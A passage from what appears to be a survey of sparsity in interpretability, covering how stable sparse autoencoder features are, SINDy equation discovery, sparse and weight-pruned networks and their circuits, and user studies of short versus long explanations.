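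Such comparisons are a good guide for someone who has labels and wants a detector, since that person can train a probe. They are less informative about whether latents are real features, because a probe has the advantage of labels and can also detect information that the network never uses.

### Changing the seed, the data or the scale

If SAEs found the network's own features, two SAEs trained on the same activations should find the same ones. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained SAEs that differed only in the random seed that sets the initial weights. For an SAE with 131,000 latents on one layer of Llama 3 8B, only 30% of the features were shared across seeds. SAEs also learned different features across seeds in other layers, two other language models and a second dataset.

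SAEs with an L1 penalty were more consistent across seeds than TopK SAEs, even at the same sparsity. This favours L1, but consistent features aren't necessarily the ones the network uses. The L1 penalty encourages absorption whatever the seed, so two L1 SAEs could easily learn the same merged latent.

The amount of training data matters too. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, compared SAEs trained on up to 50 million tokens with a reference trained on 500 million. They counted a latent as shared if its encoder and decoder directions both had a cosine similarity above 0.7 with those of the same reference latent. For Gemma 2 2B, the results were:

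| Training tokens | L1 SAE, shared latents | BatchTopK SAE, shared latents |
|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 28.4% | 2.2% |
| 25 million | 41.1% | 16.9% |
| 50 million | 47.3% | 28.9% |

Reconstruction was already close to the reference at 5 million tokens, so it was of little use for predicting whether the latents would last. In one pair of L1 SAEs, the closest counterpart to a latent for medical words was a latent for mathematical expressions and code. The comparison between designs is less reliable because some of the L1 SAEs had over 1,000 active latents per token, while the BatchTopK SAEs had 80 or 160.

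Ghosh and colleagues prove that, as the dataset grows, an SAE trained on a fixed share of it eventually agrees with one trained on all of it. But the proof assumes that every best solution has the same features, and the experiments with different seeds call that assumption into question. Ghosh and colleagues also describe a more reassuring result by Gerasimov and colleagues, who found that the latents that change between seeds contribute little to reconstruction and lie within subspaces that do recur. Two SAEs may learn the same plane but different axes within it.

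Rescaling the activations can also change the features, just as changing a variable's units can change which variables the lasso keeps. In *Readout Scaling Shapes Sparse Feature Recovery*, Xiao and Wilson (2026) studied the last step of a network, which turns activations into output scores and amplifies some directions more than others. If this step multiplies one direction by 100 and another by 1, an error in the first adds 10,000 times as much to the squared error of the output scores as an equal error in the second.

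Xiao and Wilson trained SAEs on synthetic data with this degree of scaling. The average similarity between the true and learned features was 0.506 when they trained on the scaled outputs and 0.913 when they removed the scaling, even though both versions contain the same information. But when they generated the features in the scaled space, training there worked best. For a real network, nobody knows in advance which scale matches its features.

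### Concepts that form curves

All these tests assume that each feature is a single direction. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues argue in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) that many concepts instead form curved sets, or manifolds. In Llama 3.1 8B, the activations for the days of the week form a loop, and those for years, temperatures and colours form other smooth shapes. When the researchers gradually moved an activation from the average for "Wednesday" to the average for "Thursday", the model's output probabilities changed smoothly, so the shape affects what the model does.

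An SAE can rebuild every point on a loop that lies in a plane using only a few directions. It can also divide the loop into pieces and assign a latent to each, which leaves fewer latents active for any one point. Bhalla and colleagues found that real SAEs, including L1 ones, did something in between, spreading each shape over many partly redundant latents. In the case of calendar years, some latents responded to the last digit, and so were active every ten years, while others responded to the decade.

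This could explain some of the failures above. A loop has no natural starting point, so SAEs with different seeds can divide it in different places and describe it equally well. Changing one latent may also push an activation off the curve, which would make steering unreliable. Bhalla and colleagues conclude that many negative findings arise because researchers read each latent as one concept, which doesn't fit the shape of the concepts, and not because SAEs themselves fail.

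They defend the dictionary as a whole but give up the claim that each latent is a feature of the network. Their argument also does not explain absorption in synthetic data, where every feature was a single direction. They propose studying groups of latents that tend to be active together or to exclude each other. In Llama, this method recovered the known sets for temperature and colour and found a new one for the degree of measurement uncertainty in scientific text. They call it a workaround because many latents respond to a mixture of things, which makes the groups less distinct.

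### Can the benchmarks tell good SAEs from bad ones?

A tie between a trained SAE and a random baseline might also mean the test is too crude. Chanin checked SAEBench, the standard set of tests, by running each test five times on the same SAE with different random seeds. For probing with one latent, two single runs had to differ by at least 0.035 before the difference was reliable. The gap in Korznikov and colleagues' comparison (0.72 versus 0.69) is smaller than that, although they averaged over three seeds.

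Two of the tests were misleading. One measures whether zeroing the latents for a concept harms only the probe for that concept, and the other measures whether zeroing latents removes a bias from a classifier. When Chanin zeroed 500 latents, both scores fell as training continued, so by these tests an untrained SAE would be better than a trained one.

Chanin also trained four versions of a Matryoshka SAE, each with three seeds. Only seven of 34 measures reliably distinguished the versions. Four of these measured reconstruction, two were based on the 113 probing datasets, and one measured editing. On several of the other measures, a different version scored best for each seed.

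These results weaken both sides of the argument. A tie on a noisy test doesn't show that an SAE has learned nothing, but advocates have relied on the same tests to show that their SAEs improved. Reconstruction measures distinguish SAEs most clearly, but Chanin and Garriga-Alonso showed that a wrong dictionary can reconstruct better than the true one.

### Interventions and exploration

The best evidence that latents correspond to something the network uses comes from changing them. For example, in the name-swapping experiment by Cunningham and colleagues, the sparse dictionary needed fewer changes. In the editing test on Gemma, a fully trained BatchTopK SAE scored 0.72 and one with a random decoder scored 0.55, so learning the directions helped. The advantage was much smaller in a later layer, where the scores were 0.51 and 0.49.

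A successful intervention shows that a direction affects the output, but not that the network uses it as a single unit or that its label is complete. For example, zeroing the latent for "short" affected the model's ability to identify the word's first letter, so a label describing only the word's meaning would be incomplete.

Other uses don't need a unique dictionary. *BehaviorBox* (2025) uses an SAE to find kinds of text on which language models perform differently. The SAE's inputs combine a representation of each word in context with the probabilities that the models give that word. If a latent suggests that one model is worse at some kind of text, a researcher can test this on new examples, even if another seed would not have produced the same latent. Peng, Movva and colleagues recommend this kind of use in the title of their 2025 paper, *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknown Concepts,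 Not to Act on Known Concepts* (cited in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, 2026). Paulo and Belrose similarly suggest treating the latents as a useful way to divide up the activations rather than as a complete list of the features the model uses.

An incomplete list of features is still useful for exploration, because each discovery is checked separately, but it is weak evidence that a model lacks a feature. An SAE can miss a feature that is rare or that another latent has absorbed, so the absence of a latent for deception is poor evidence that the model does not represent deception.

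## Can sparsity penalties recover physical laws and network circuits?

Researchers fit an SAE to a network that is already trained, so the explanation its latents give can differ from what the network computes. Another option is to make the model itself simple enough to read. In physics, the model can be an equation that relates a few measured quantities, and researchers hope it is the law behind the data. In machine learning, it can be a network with so few connections that a person can trace them. Reading the model directly avoids the risk that a separate explanation misdescribes it, but an equation can still be the wrong law, and someone still has to work out what a network's connections do.

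### Equations of motion

Brunton, Proctor and Kutz (2015), in *Discovering governing equations from data*, introduced SINDy (sparse identification of nonlinear dynamics). It assumes that only a few terms govern how a system changes, and looks for them in four steps:

1. Record the system's variables at many moments and estimate how fast each one is changing.
2. Build a library of candidate terms, such as x, y, x² and xy, and compute each term at every moment.
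3. Fit each variable's rate of change by least squares as a weighted sum of all the candidate terms.
4. Set every coefficient smaller than a cut-off to zero, refit the others, and repeat until the set of terms stops changing.

Their best-known example is the Lorenz system, a simplified model of convection in the atmosphere that behaves chaotically:

rate of change of x = −10x + 10y

rate of change of y = 28x − y − xz

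rate of change of z = xy − (8/3)z

A library of all products of x, y and z up to degree three has 20 terms: one constant, three linear, six quadratic and ten cubic. The three equations therefore have 60 possible coefficients, of which seven are non-zero. Brunton and colleagues used a larger library, up to degree five, which has 56 terms and gives 168 possible coefficients. From 100,000 time steps, SINDy selected exactly the right seven, with values within 0.03% of the true ones.

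A lasso could replace the last two steps, and Brunton and colleagues write that it works well on this type of data. They offer thresholding as an alternative because it is simple and converges in a few rounds, while the lasso can be slow on very large data sets. Refitting also avoids the lasso's shrinkage, which would distort the constants of a law. The lasso might also have trouble with the library, because powers of the same variable can be correlated. If x is normally distributed around zero, for example, x and x³ have a correlation of 0.77. Zhao and Yu showed that correlations between variables can make the lasso keep a wrong variable at every useful λ.

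Like an L1 penalty, thresholding depends on the units. If someone records x, y and z in units a hundred times smaller, every reading is a hundred times larger. The linear coefficients stay the same, but those of xz and xy shrink from −1 and 1 to −0.01 and 0.01. A cut-off of 0.1 would then delete both terms, leaving linear equations, which cannot produce chaos.

### When SINDy finds the wrong equation

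Noise is a problem because estimating a rate of change magnifies measurement errors. The Lorenz readings are 0.001 time units apart. If each reading of x has an error with a standard deviation of 0.01, dividing the difference between two neighbouring readings by 0.001 gives a rate with an error of about 14. The Lorenz test was milder, since Brunton and colleagues added noise with a variance of at most 10 directly to the rates of change. They found that as noise increases, SINDy starts to pick the wrong terms before the coefficients become very inaccurate. For noisy readings, they smooth the estimated rates. *A toolkit for data-driven discovery of governing equations in high-noise regimes* (2021) describes later remedies, including an integral form of SINDy that works with averages over regions.

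SINDy also needs two conditions to hold, according to *Discovery of Nonlinear Multiscale Systems* (2018). The researcher must have measured the variables that drive the system, and the library must be rich enough to express the true equation. For example, suppose a pendulum's acceleration is −sin θ, where θ is its angle in radians. If the library contains only powers of θ up to the third, data from small swings lead to an equation close to −θ + θ³/6. At an angle of 0.5, both formulas give −0.479. At an angle of 3, the true acceleration is −0.14, but the approximation gives 1.5, which has the wrong sign.

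An equation that is sparse in one set of coordinates can be less sparse in another, just as rotating the axes changes an L1 norm. If we describe the Lorenz system by u = x + y and v = x − y instead of x and y, the same motion needs 11 terms instead of seven:

rate of change of u = 13.5u + 4.5v − 0.5uz − 0.5vz

rate of change of v = −13.5u − 24.5v + 0.5uz + 0.5vz

rate of change of z = 0.25u² − 0.25v² − (8/3)z

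These equations are still short enough for SINDy to find, but a nonlinear change of coordinates can require terms the library lacks. *Data-driven discovery of coordinates and governing equations* (2019) therefore looks for the coordinates and the equations together.

Even with suitable terms and coordinates, two different equations may fit the data equally well. Brunton and colleagues simulated a fluid flowing past a cylinder and reduced the flow to three coordinates. The accepted equations contain the quadratic terms xz and yz. Once the flow settles into regular vortex shedding, z stays close to x² + y², so xz is nearly equal to x³ + xy². Given only data from the settled flow, SINDy returned cubic terms. It found the correct quadratic terms when they added data from before the flow settled.

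The result is impressive because experts had taken about 30 years to explain this flow, but one of the three coordinates SINDy used came from the research that finally explained it. The sparse equations also only roughly reproduced the flow from a new, more violent starting state. Brunton and colleagues could get an almost perfect match by relaxing the sparsity, but this added higher-order terms that took the equations further from the accepted theory.

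### Finding forces inside a neural network

SINDy requires someone to list the candidate terms in advance. In *Discovering Symbolic Models from Deep Learning with Inductive Biases* (2020), Cranmer, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues instead train a graph neural network on the data and then search for formulas that describe its parts. One part of the network computes a message, a list of up to 100 numbers, for every pair of particles. The network adds up the messages each particle receives, and a second part turns the total into that particle's acceleration.

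Forces add up in the same way, so the messages might come to represent forces. If the network predicts perfectly for any number of particles, its second part must turn the sum of two messages into the sum of the accelerations they would produce separately, so it is linear in the messages. If a message has only as many components as the force, two or three, this linear step can be reversed, and each component must be a linear combination of the force's components. With 100 components the argument fails, because a message can also contain numbers that have no effect on the acceleration.

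Cranmer and colleagues compared four ways of training the messages. The standard network had 100 unrestricted components, and the bottleneck network had only two or three. The L1 network had 100 components and an added loss of 0.01 times the sum of their absolute values. The last used a KL penalty, which treats each component as a noisy signal and penalises the information that it carries. There were eight simulated systems, with four kinds of force in two and three dimensions. To measure how well the messages matched the forces, they took the two or three components that varied most (or, for the KL network, had the highest KL values) and fitted them with the true forces. An R² of 1 is a perfect fit:

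| Messages | Force laws recovered | R², 3D force of 1/r² | R², 3D charges | Prediction error, 3D charges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0 of 8 | 0.002 | 0.013 | 1.2 |
| Bottleneck | 8 of 8 | 0.994 | 0.980 | 0.99 |
| L1 penalty | 6 of 8 | 0.977 | 0.002 | 0.94 |
| KL penalty | 4 of 8 | 0.214 | 0.425 | 4.2 |

With the L1 penalty, the messages correlated closely with the forces in every system except the two with electric charges. Cranmer and colleagues write that the L1 network showed the highest correlations, but in their figures the bottleneck did at least as well in seven of the eight systems. The bottleneck requires knowing how many dimensions the force has, so the L1 penalty is more useful when that number is unknown. Accurate prediction does not guarantee that the messages will match the forces. For charges in three dimensions, the L1 network predicted better than the other three,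 yet its main message components had almost no linear relation to the forces.

To turn messages into formulas, Cranmer and colleagues used symbolic regression, which combines and mutates formulas at random and keeps the ones that are simple and accurate. When they ran it directly on data from six particles, it found nothing meaningful. For the messages of an L1 network trained on springs in two dimensions, it found, after rounding and rearranging,

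message ≈ (0.60Δx + 1.36Δy) × (1 − 1/r)

where Δx and Δy are the distances between two particles along each axis and r is the total distance. This is the force of a spring with a natural length of 1, measured along a slanted direction.

They then used nearby clumps of dark matter to predict how much denser than average the matter around a given clump is, a problem without a known answer. In the L1 network, only one of the 100 message components varied noticeably. The resulting formula had an average error of 0.088, compared with 0.121 for a formula designed by hand. Its fitted exponent on distance is about 20, so neighbours count almost equally up to a certain distance and hardly at all beyond it. The hand-designed formula has a similar cut-off.

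Cranmer and colleagues also repeated the process without the densest 20% of clumps and got a formula of the same form. On the clumps used for training, the network had an error of 0.063 and the formula 0.081. On the excluded clumps, the network's error rose to 0.142, while the formula's rose only to 0.089. The formula therefore seems to describe dark matter better than the network does. But it is an incomplete explanation of the network, because their predictions differ substantially on dense clumps.

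### L1 penalties on network weights

As with the L1 penalty in an SAE, the network can lower the penalty on messages without making them sparser, by shrinking the messages and enlarging the weights applied to them. Cranmer and colleagues also used a very weak L2 penalty on the weights, which limits this rescaling. When the L1 penalty is applied to the weights instead, similar rescaling between two layers changes the penalty's effect.

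Consider a ReLU unit with one input weight w and one output weight v. For an input x, it contributes v × ReLU(wx) to the next layer. If we multiply w by a positive number c and divide v by c, the contribution stays the same. Training can therefore choose whichever c gives the lowest penalty:

- With an L1 penalty, c|w| + |v|/c has a minimum of 2√|wv|.
- With an L2 penalty, c²w² + v²/c² has a minimum of 2|wv|.

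Both minima occur when the two weights are equal in size. If weights of 8 and 2 both become 4, the L1 penalty falls from 10 to 8 and the L2 penalty falls from 68 to 32.

The product |wv| is the unit's strength, or how much the unit affects the next layer for a given input. An L2 penalty on the weights is thus an L1 penalty on strength, and it can remove a unit completely, even though the L2 penalty in ridge regression never removes a variable. An L1 penalty on the weights is a penalty on the square root of strength. Reducing a unit's strength from 1 to 0.01 lowers the L2 penalty from 2 to 0.02, but the L1 penalty only from 2 to 0.2.

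The square root makes it harder for a unit to start contributing. In the lasso, a variable enters as soon as it would lower the loss faster than λ. If λ is 0.1 and a unit's loss reduction equals its strength, a unit of strength s lowers the loss by s but adds a penalty of 0.2√s, so it reduces the total only if s is above 0.04. If training starts with the unit at zero, small steps will leave it there, however useful it could become. The solution therefore depends on the starting point, and the lasso's guarantee that any local minimum is the lowest no longer applies. An advantage of the square root is that it shrinks strong units less than the lasso would.

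If a unit has several inputs, the L2 penalty becomes 2|v| times the length of its input weight vector. This acts like the group lasso, so it removes whole units but doesn't tend to remove single connections. An L1 penalty can remove single connections too, but simple gradient steps can jump over zero. For example, with λ at 1 and a step size of 0.01, a weight of 0.004 that has no effect on the loss moves to −0.006 and then back. Researchers therefore often follow the penalty with pruning, which deletes the smallest weights.

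### Modular training and Kolmogorov–Arnold networks

Two methods for training readable networks use L1 terms. The first, brain-inspired modular training, from *Seeing is Believing* (2023), gives every unit a position in space and multiplies the L1 penalty on each weight by the length of the connection. A weight of 0.5 over a distance of 3 adds as much to the penalty as a weight of 1.5 over a distance of 1. This encourages local connections, so units that work together can form visible clusters.

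Kolmogorov–Arnold networks (KANs) have a learned curve on each connection instead of a single weight. To compute exp(sin(πx) + y²), for example, a KAN needs only three curves: a sine, a square and an exponential. *KAN* (2024) starts with a larger network, penalises the curves during training and then prunes it. The L1 penalty on a curve is its average absolute output over the data.

This L1 penalty alone did not make KANs sparse enough, so *KAN* adds an entropy penalty, which is lower when a few curves account for most of the L1 total. Two curves with average outputs of 1 and 1 have the same L1 penalty as two with 2 and 0, but their entropy is 0.69 instead of zero. The L1 penalty is also easier to lower without increasing sparsity in a KAN than in a ReLU network. If one curve's output becomes ten times smaller and the next curve becomes ten times narrower to match, the L1 penalty on the first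 curve falls tenfold and the penalty on the next stays the same.

Later KANs differ in where the penalty applies. According to *A Practitioner's Guide to Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks* (2025), some versions apply L1 directly to the weights that define the curves. *Optimized Architectures for Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks* (2025) argues that oversized KANs are harder to interpret, and instead uses learned gates and an L0 penalty to remove connections.

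### Weight-sparse transformers

Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, trained small language models with very few non-zero weights on Python code. After each training step, they set all but the largest weights in every matrix to zero, rather than using an L1 penalty. Over the first half of training, they lowered the number of weights they kept. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 was non-zero. On a small language-modelling task, a smooth approximation to an L0 penalty gave slightly higher loss than this method at every level of sparsity.

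They then looked for circuits, the parts of a model that perform a particular task. They wrote 20 tasks in which the model must choose between two continuations, such as closing a string with a single or a double quotation mark. A node is a single neuron or channel, and an edge is a non-zero weight between two nodes. For each task, they searched for the smallest set of nodes that achieved a loss of 0.15, equivalent to giving the right answer a probability of about 86%. They deleted a node by mean ablation, which fixes its activation at its average over the training data.

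Circuits in a sparse model had about one-sixteenth as many edges as those in a dense model with a similar loss on the training data. Some of this difference probably comes from the search method, which deletes nodes rather than edges, so every non-zero weight between two remaining nodes counts as an edge. If ten nodes feed into ten others, a dense model has 100 edges between them even if the task needs only ten. Gao and colleagues say pruning edges directly would be better.

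The circuit for closing strings has 12 nodes and nine edges. One neuron in an early layer detects an opening quotation mark, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. A later attention head, a component that copies information between tokens, uses the first neuron to find the mark and the second to copy its type to the end of the string. The two neurons and two attention channels involved have 41 edges in total, so someone reading the weights without knowing the task would also have to consider the other 32.

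Gao and colleagues could also use a circuit to predict mistakes. One model averages a signal for opening brackets over all the preceding tokens, and closes a list with two brackets instead of one if the average is high enough. A long nested list should therefore dilute the signal. The complete model did fail on long lists, and so did dense models of similar ability. This successful prediction on new inputs is better evidence for the explanation than the circuit's small size. However, Gao and colleagues explained only three circuits by hand, all chosen because they looked simple, and each took about a day.

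### Are the circuits faithful?

For each circuit, the model could still do the task when all nodes outside the circuit were held at their averages, so the circuit was sufficient. Deleting the circuit and leaving everything else intact sharply reduced performance, so it was also necessary.

Mean ablation can make a circuit look cleaner than it is. Suppose a node outside the circuit is usually at 0 but rises to 10 on one input in 100 and disrupts the answer. Fixing it at its average of 0.1 removes the disruption. A stricter method, causal scrubbing, replaces each supposedly irrelevant activation with one from a random input. It also requires that any two activations with the same supposed meaning be interchangeable. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their circuits are not fully faithful by this standard. When they restricted every node in a circuit to two values, the circuits still performed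 well on some tasks but not on others.

The models also need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of similar ability, partly because graphics processors are built to multiply solid blocks of numbers. Allowing fewer non-zero weights makes circuits smaller but predictions worse. Widening the model while keeping the same number of non-zero weights makes circuits smaller and predictions better, but Gao and colleagues had difficulty keeping models interpretable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights. They think such models are unlikely ever to match the most capable dense ones.

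*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) supports the claim that sparse models are easier to interpret. It tests whether single weights can be explained, using one of Gao and colleagues' models, a matched sparse and dense pair trained on simple stories, and the dense model Pythia-70M. A substantial fraction of the non-zero weights in the sparse models could be explained, a far larger fraction than in the dense models. But explaining each weight does not yet show how thousands of them work together.

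### Explaining existing dense models

Pruning a dense model after training would take much less compute than training a sparse one, but it does not seem to bring the same benefit. *Sparse but Not Simpler* (2026) pruned a vision transformer and found that its weights became more modular, but the circuits for recognising 20 classes became slightly larger on average. With 90% of the weights removed, the average circuit's share of all nodes rose by 1.46 percentage points under mean ablation, but by only 0.18 points when the replacement activations came from images of other classes. With 70% removed, the increases were 0.70 and 1.09 points, respectively.

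Pruning can also change what a circuit does while leaving its parts in place. *Mechanistic Failure Modes of Weight Pruning in Transformer Language Models* (Faumi, 2026) examines a known circuit of 26 attention heads in GPT-2 that works out which of two names should complete a sentence. After Faumi removed the 30% of neurons that ranked lowest by magnitude, all 26 heads were still there, but the ones that normally promote the right name worked against it, and the model chose correctly only 17.7% of the time.

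Gao and colleagues trained a sparse model together with maps, called bridges, that convert its activations into those of an existing dense model and back. They took a channel in the sparse model that represents the type of quotation mark, switched it from double to single, and passed the change through a bridge. The dense model then became much more likely to close a double-quoted string with a single quote. A similar edit, meant to make the dense model end a line of code with a colon, had a weaker effect.

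## Do people understand sparse explanations better?

Gao and colleagues needed about a day to explain each of their small circuits, so even a short explanation can take a lot of work. Only experiments with readers can show whether fewer terms help. These experiments measure how well people predict a model's output, whether they spot its errors, whether they trust it the right amount, and how plausible they find the explanation. People trust a model the right amount when they follow it where it is more accurate than their own judgement and depart from it where it is not.

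### Guessing a model's apartment prices

Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, ran four experiments with 3,800 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk and registered their hypotheses beforehand. Participants estimated the prices of apartments on the Upper West Side of New York with the help of a linear model. In the first experiment, the researchers randomly gave 998 people a model with either two features or eight, and either showed or hid its coefficients. Another 252 people had no model. The two-feature model was

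price = $350,000 × bathrooms + $1,000 × square feet − $260,000

The eight-feature model kept these terms and added six more, such as the number of bedrooms and the distance to the subway. For ordinary apartments, both models' predictions were the same when rounded to the nearest $100,000, and everyone could see all eight facts about each apartment. Any difference in people's behaviour therefore came from how the researchers presented the model.

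After ten practice apartments, participants worked through twelve new ones. For each one, they guessed what the model would predict, saw its prediction, and then gave their own estimate of the price.

People who saw the two coefficients guessed the model's predictions best. The reported test statistic implies that their average error was about 0.9 standard deviations below that of the other three groups. People who saw eight coefficients did worst, even compared with those who saw none.

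This result agrees with Wong and colleagues' guessing test on sparse and dense last layers. The apartment study is the cleaner comparison, though, because its participants saw every coefficient of the longer model.

### Following advice and catching mistakes

Being able to predict the model did not help people use it. On the ten ordinary apartments, participants would have been more accurate on average if they had copied the model's predictions. But people who saw a model with two coefficients departed from its predictions about as much as people who used an eight-feature model with hidden coefficients. The two-coefficient group reported more confidence in the model, by 0.25 points on a five-point scale, though this difference was not significant when the researchers repeated the experiment.

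The last two apartments tested whether participants would notice a mistake in the model's prediction. One was invented, with one bedroom, three bathrooms and 726 square feet. The formula adds $350,000 per bathroom regardless of the number of bedrooms, so it gives about $1.5 million, which is far too high. Participants who could see the coefficients stayed closer to this price than those who could not, even though the coefficients reveal the fault. The other apartment was real, with one bedroom and two bathrooms, and had sold for $649,000. The two-feature model predicted $1.19 million. Seeing the coefficients made no significant difference to how far participants departed from this prediction, but participants with no model came closer to the true price than those who had one.

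The later experiments looked for the cause:

- The second, with 750 people, divided the prices by ten to match typical American ones, and the results were much the same.
- The third, with 1,000 people, asked for an estimate of every apartment before introducing the model. Visible coefficients no longer made mistakes harder to catch. People also moved from their first estimates towards the model's predictions by similar amounts, whether they saw two coefficients or had the hidden eight-feature model.
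- The fourth, with 800 people, used only the two-feature model and dropped the guessing step. The harmful effect of visible coefficients returned, but it largely disappeared when a message in red warned that the apartment was unusual.

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest that the coefficients overload people with information, causing them to overlook odd features of the apartment. Two coefficients and a constant are not much to read, so people may be distracted rather than overloaded. Either way, two simple remedies are to ask people for their own estimate first or to flag unusual cases.

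These results come from lay people using one model for a few minutes. The researchers designed the three-bathroom apartment by reading the formula and seeing that it would overvalue bathrooms. A short formula can evidently help someone looking for faults, even if it does not help someone estimating prices.

### How many concepts can people use?

Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022) tested longer lists in *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*. To explain a network that classifies scenes, they fitted a logistic regression that predicts the network's output from labelled concepts, such as "bed" or "sofa". They varied an L1 penalty to produce explanations with a total of 8, 16 or 32 concepts.

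The 125 participants, also from Mechanical Turk, saw a photograph and ticked the concepts they could find in it. Software added up the scores for four possible scenes as they ticked, and they then chose the scene they thought the network had predicted. A comparison group saw ten example images for each scene instead of concepts. The accuracy figures for the concept groups below assume that participants chose the scene with the highest score:

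| | 8 concepts | 16 concepts | 32 concepts | Example images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concepts present that people recognised | 71.7% | 61.0% | 56.8% | – |
| Median time per image | 17.4 s | 27.5 s | 46.2 s | 11.6 s |
| Accuracy in predicting the network | 64.8% | 63.2% | 63.6% | 60.0% |

People spent more time on longer lists and missed more of the concepts, perhaps because they hurried. The median time per concept fell from 2.2 seconds with eight concepts to 1.4 seconds with 32, but accuracy hardly changed. The lead over example images is also small relative to the standard deviations of 24 and 30 percentage points.

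The software did all the arithmetic, so participants did not have to work through the explanation in their heads. Ramaswamy and colleagues used only photographs for which the correct concepts lead to the network's actual prediction, so someone who recognised every concept correctly would have scored 100%. The errors therefore came from misjudging whether things like a "sconce" were in the picture, and shortening the list from 32 concepts to eight did not prevent them.

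Participants then chose the length they preferred, after seeing how often explanations of each length matched the network. Of these participants, 28% chose 8 concepts, 33% chose 16, 21% chose 32 and only 6% chose 64. Ramaswamy and colleagues call 32 an upper bound, which seems too strong because accuracy on the recognition task was flat up to 32 concepts and nobody tried it with 64. The figure mainly reflects what lay people prefer, and the researchers acknowledge that a developer looking for a bug might accept a longer explanation.

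### Longer rules can seem more plausible

*On Cognitive Preferences and the Plausibility of Rule-based Models* (Fürnkranz, Kliegr and Paulheim, 2018) distinguishes between comprehensible and plausible rules. A rule is comprehensible if people make few mistakes when they apply it, and plausible if they are likely to accept it. The paper gives the example of a rule that the temperature rises on odd-numbered days and falls on even-numbered ones, which is easy to apply but which nobody would believe.

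To test plausibility, they showed people pairs of rules, one short and one long, that mostly covered similar numbers of cases with similar accuracy. One short rule called a mushroom edible if it smells of anise. Its longer rival required broad gills, a smooth stalk above the ring, a single ring and a brown spore print. Participants rated which rule in each pair was more plausible. The table gives Kendall's τ, a rank correlation between −1 and 1, which is positive if people favoured the longer rule:

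| Subject of the rules | Rule pairs | Judgements | τ | τ after a check on "and" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic accidents by country | 80 | 408 | 0.05 | – |
| Quality of living in cities | 36 | 184 | 0.20 | −0.03 |
| Film ratings | 32 | 160 | −0.01 | – |
| Mushrooms | 10 | 250 | 0.37 | 0.28 |

People preferred longer rules for cities and mushrooms, and showed no significant preference for the other two subjects. The mushroom result is less secure than 250 judgements would normally make it, because they cover only ten pairs of rules.

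Some of the preference may come from misreading the word "and". "He invited friends and colleagues" usually means everyone in either group, not just the people in both. Someone who reads a rule this way will think each extra condition makes the rule cover more cases, when it makes it cover fewer. Fürnkranz and colleagues therefore repeated the test with a new group and added quiz questions that people could pass only if they understood "and" as logicians do. The preference disappeared for cities but not for mushrooms. However, the share of people who failed the quiz rose from 11% to 31% for cities and from 13% to 44% for mushrooms, so the second group may have differed from the first in other ways.

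Readers may also favour longer rules on weak evidence, because these rules often cover few cases and fit them slightly better by chance. One short rule predicted that English-language films get bad ratings, and was right for 52% of 995 films. Adding the condition that the film came out in 2010 made it right for 53% of 55 films. When participants saw figures like these, they tended to prefer the rule with the higher percentage (τ = 0.24), but the number of films made no significant difference.

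Plausibility is also a poor guide to faithfulness. Ramaswamy and colleagues examined an explanation that gave "toilet", "shower", "countertop", "bathtub" and "screen door" as the main concepts behind the prediction "bathroom". The list sounds plausible, but all five concepts were harder for a network to learn than the class "bathroom" itself, so it is doubtful that the classifier recognises these objects first and infers the room from them.

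### Seven plus or minus two

Researchers often justify short explanations by citing a 1956 paper by the psychologist George Miller. For example, Sun and colleagues, who introduced the Sparse Explanation Value, cite it for the claim that people can handle only 7 ± 2 "cognitive entities" at once. They treat five to seven features as the upper limit for a sparse explanation.

Miller discussed two kinds of task. In absolute judgement, people hear one tone at a time and identify it from a set they have learned. They start to make mistakes when the set has more than about six pitches. In tests of immediate memory, people hear a list of digits or words once and can repeat about seven items. Miller suspected that the similarity between the two numbers was a coincidence.

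Neither task resembles reading an explanation that stays on the page. A nurse adding up a 12-line score has to remember only a running total and can recheck any line. Memory matters more when someone has to apply a rule without looking at it, or combine several terms at once because they interact. Even then, Miller's limit applies to chunks, which are units a person already knows. "Hypertension" is one chunk for a doctor but may be several for a patient who has to remember what it means, so the limit does not translate into a fixed number of terms. In Ramaswamy and colleagues' study, 54% of participants preferred 16 or 32 concepts, well above the nine that "seven plus or minus two" would allow.

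*How do Humans Understand Explanations from Machine Learning Systems?* also uses the idea of chunks. One explanation in that 2018 paper begins by defining an alien who is "checking the news" or "coughing" as "windy", and later lines can use the new word. The researchers expected each such definition to slow readers down, because it gives them another idea to process. In a follow-up, *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation* (2019), they expected a named definition to be quicker to use than long clauses that repeat the same combination. If both expectations are right, the number of terms alone cannot predict how long an explanation takes to read.

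### When the terms are unclear

An explanation can be short and still make little sense. Ramaswamy and colleagues explained the same scene classifier with two sets of labelled images. For the class "hockey arena", the main concepts were "grandstand", "goal", "ice rink" and "scoreboard" with one set, but only "plaything" and "road" with the other. The second list is half as long, but a reader would struggle to connect it with hockey.

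Familiar words can also be confusing when a coefficient has an unexpected sign. Bertsimas, Jaillet and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Explanations of Linear Models*, give a model that predicts a child's age from height and weight, both on a common scale:

age = 2.12 × height − 0.94 × weight

Heavier children are usually older, so the minus sign looks like a mistake. It makes sense only if the reader knows that the model compares children of the same height, among whom the heavier ones tend to be younger. The order in which we introduce the terms also matters. If we start with height, the model's squared error falls from 2.04 to 1.13, then to 0.25 with weight added. If we start with weight, the error first rises to 4.74. Both explanations have two steps and end with the same model, so we can't distinguish them by counting terms.

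Fürnkranz and colleagues review earlier studies with conflicting findings on whether smaller models are easier to understand. Huysmans and colleagues found in 2011 that people answered questions about larger models more slowly, less accurately and with less confidence. In the same year, Allahyari and Lavesson asked 100 students to compare models. The students found larger models more comprehensible when the subject was labour, which they were expected to know about, but preferred smaller ones when the subject was contact lenses, which they were not expected to know about. In 1993, Kononenko reported that medical experts rejected some rules as too short and preferred explanations that listed the weight of every attribute for and against a conclusion.

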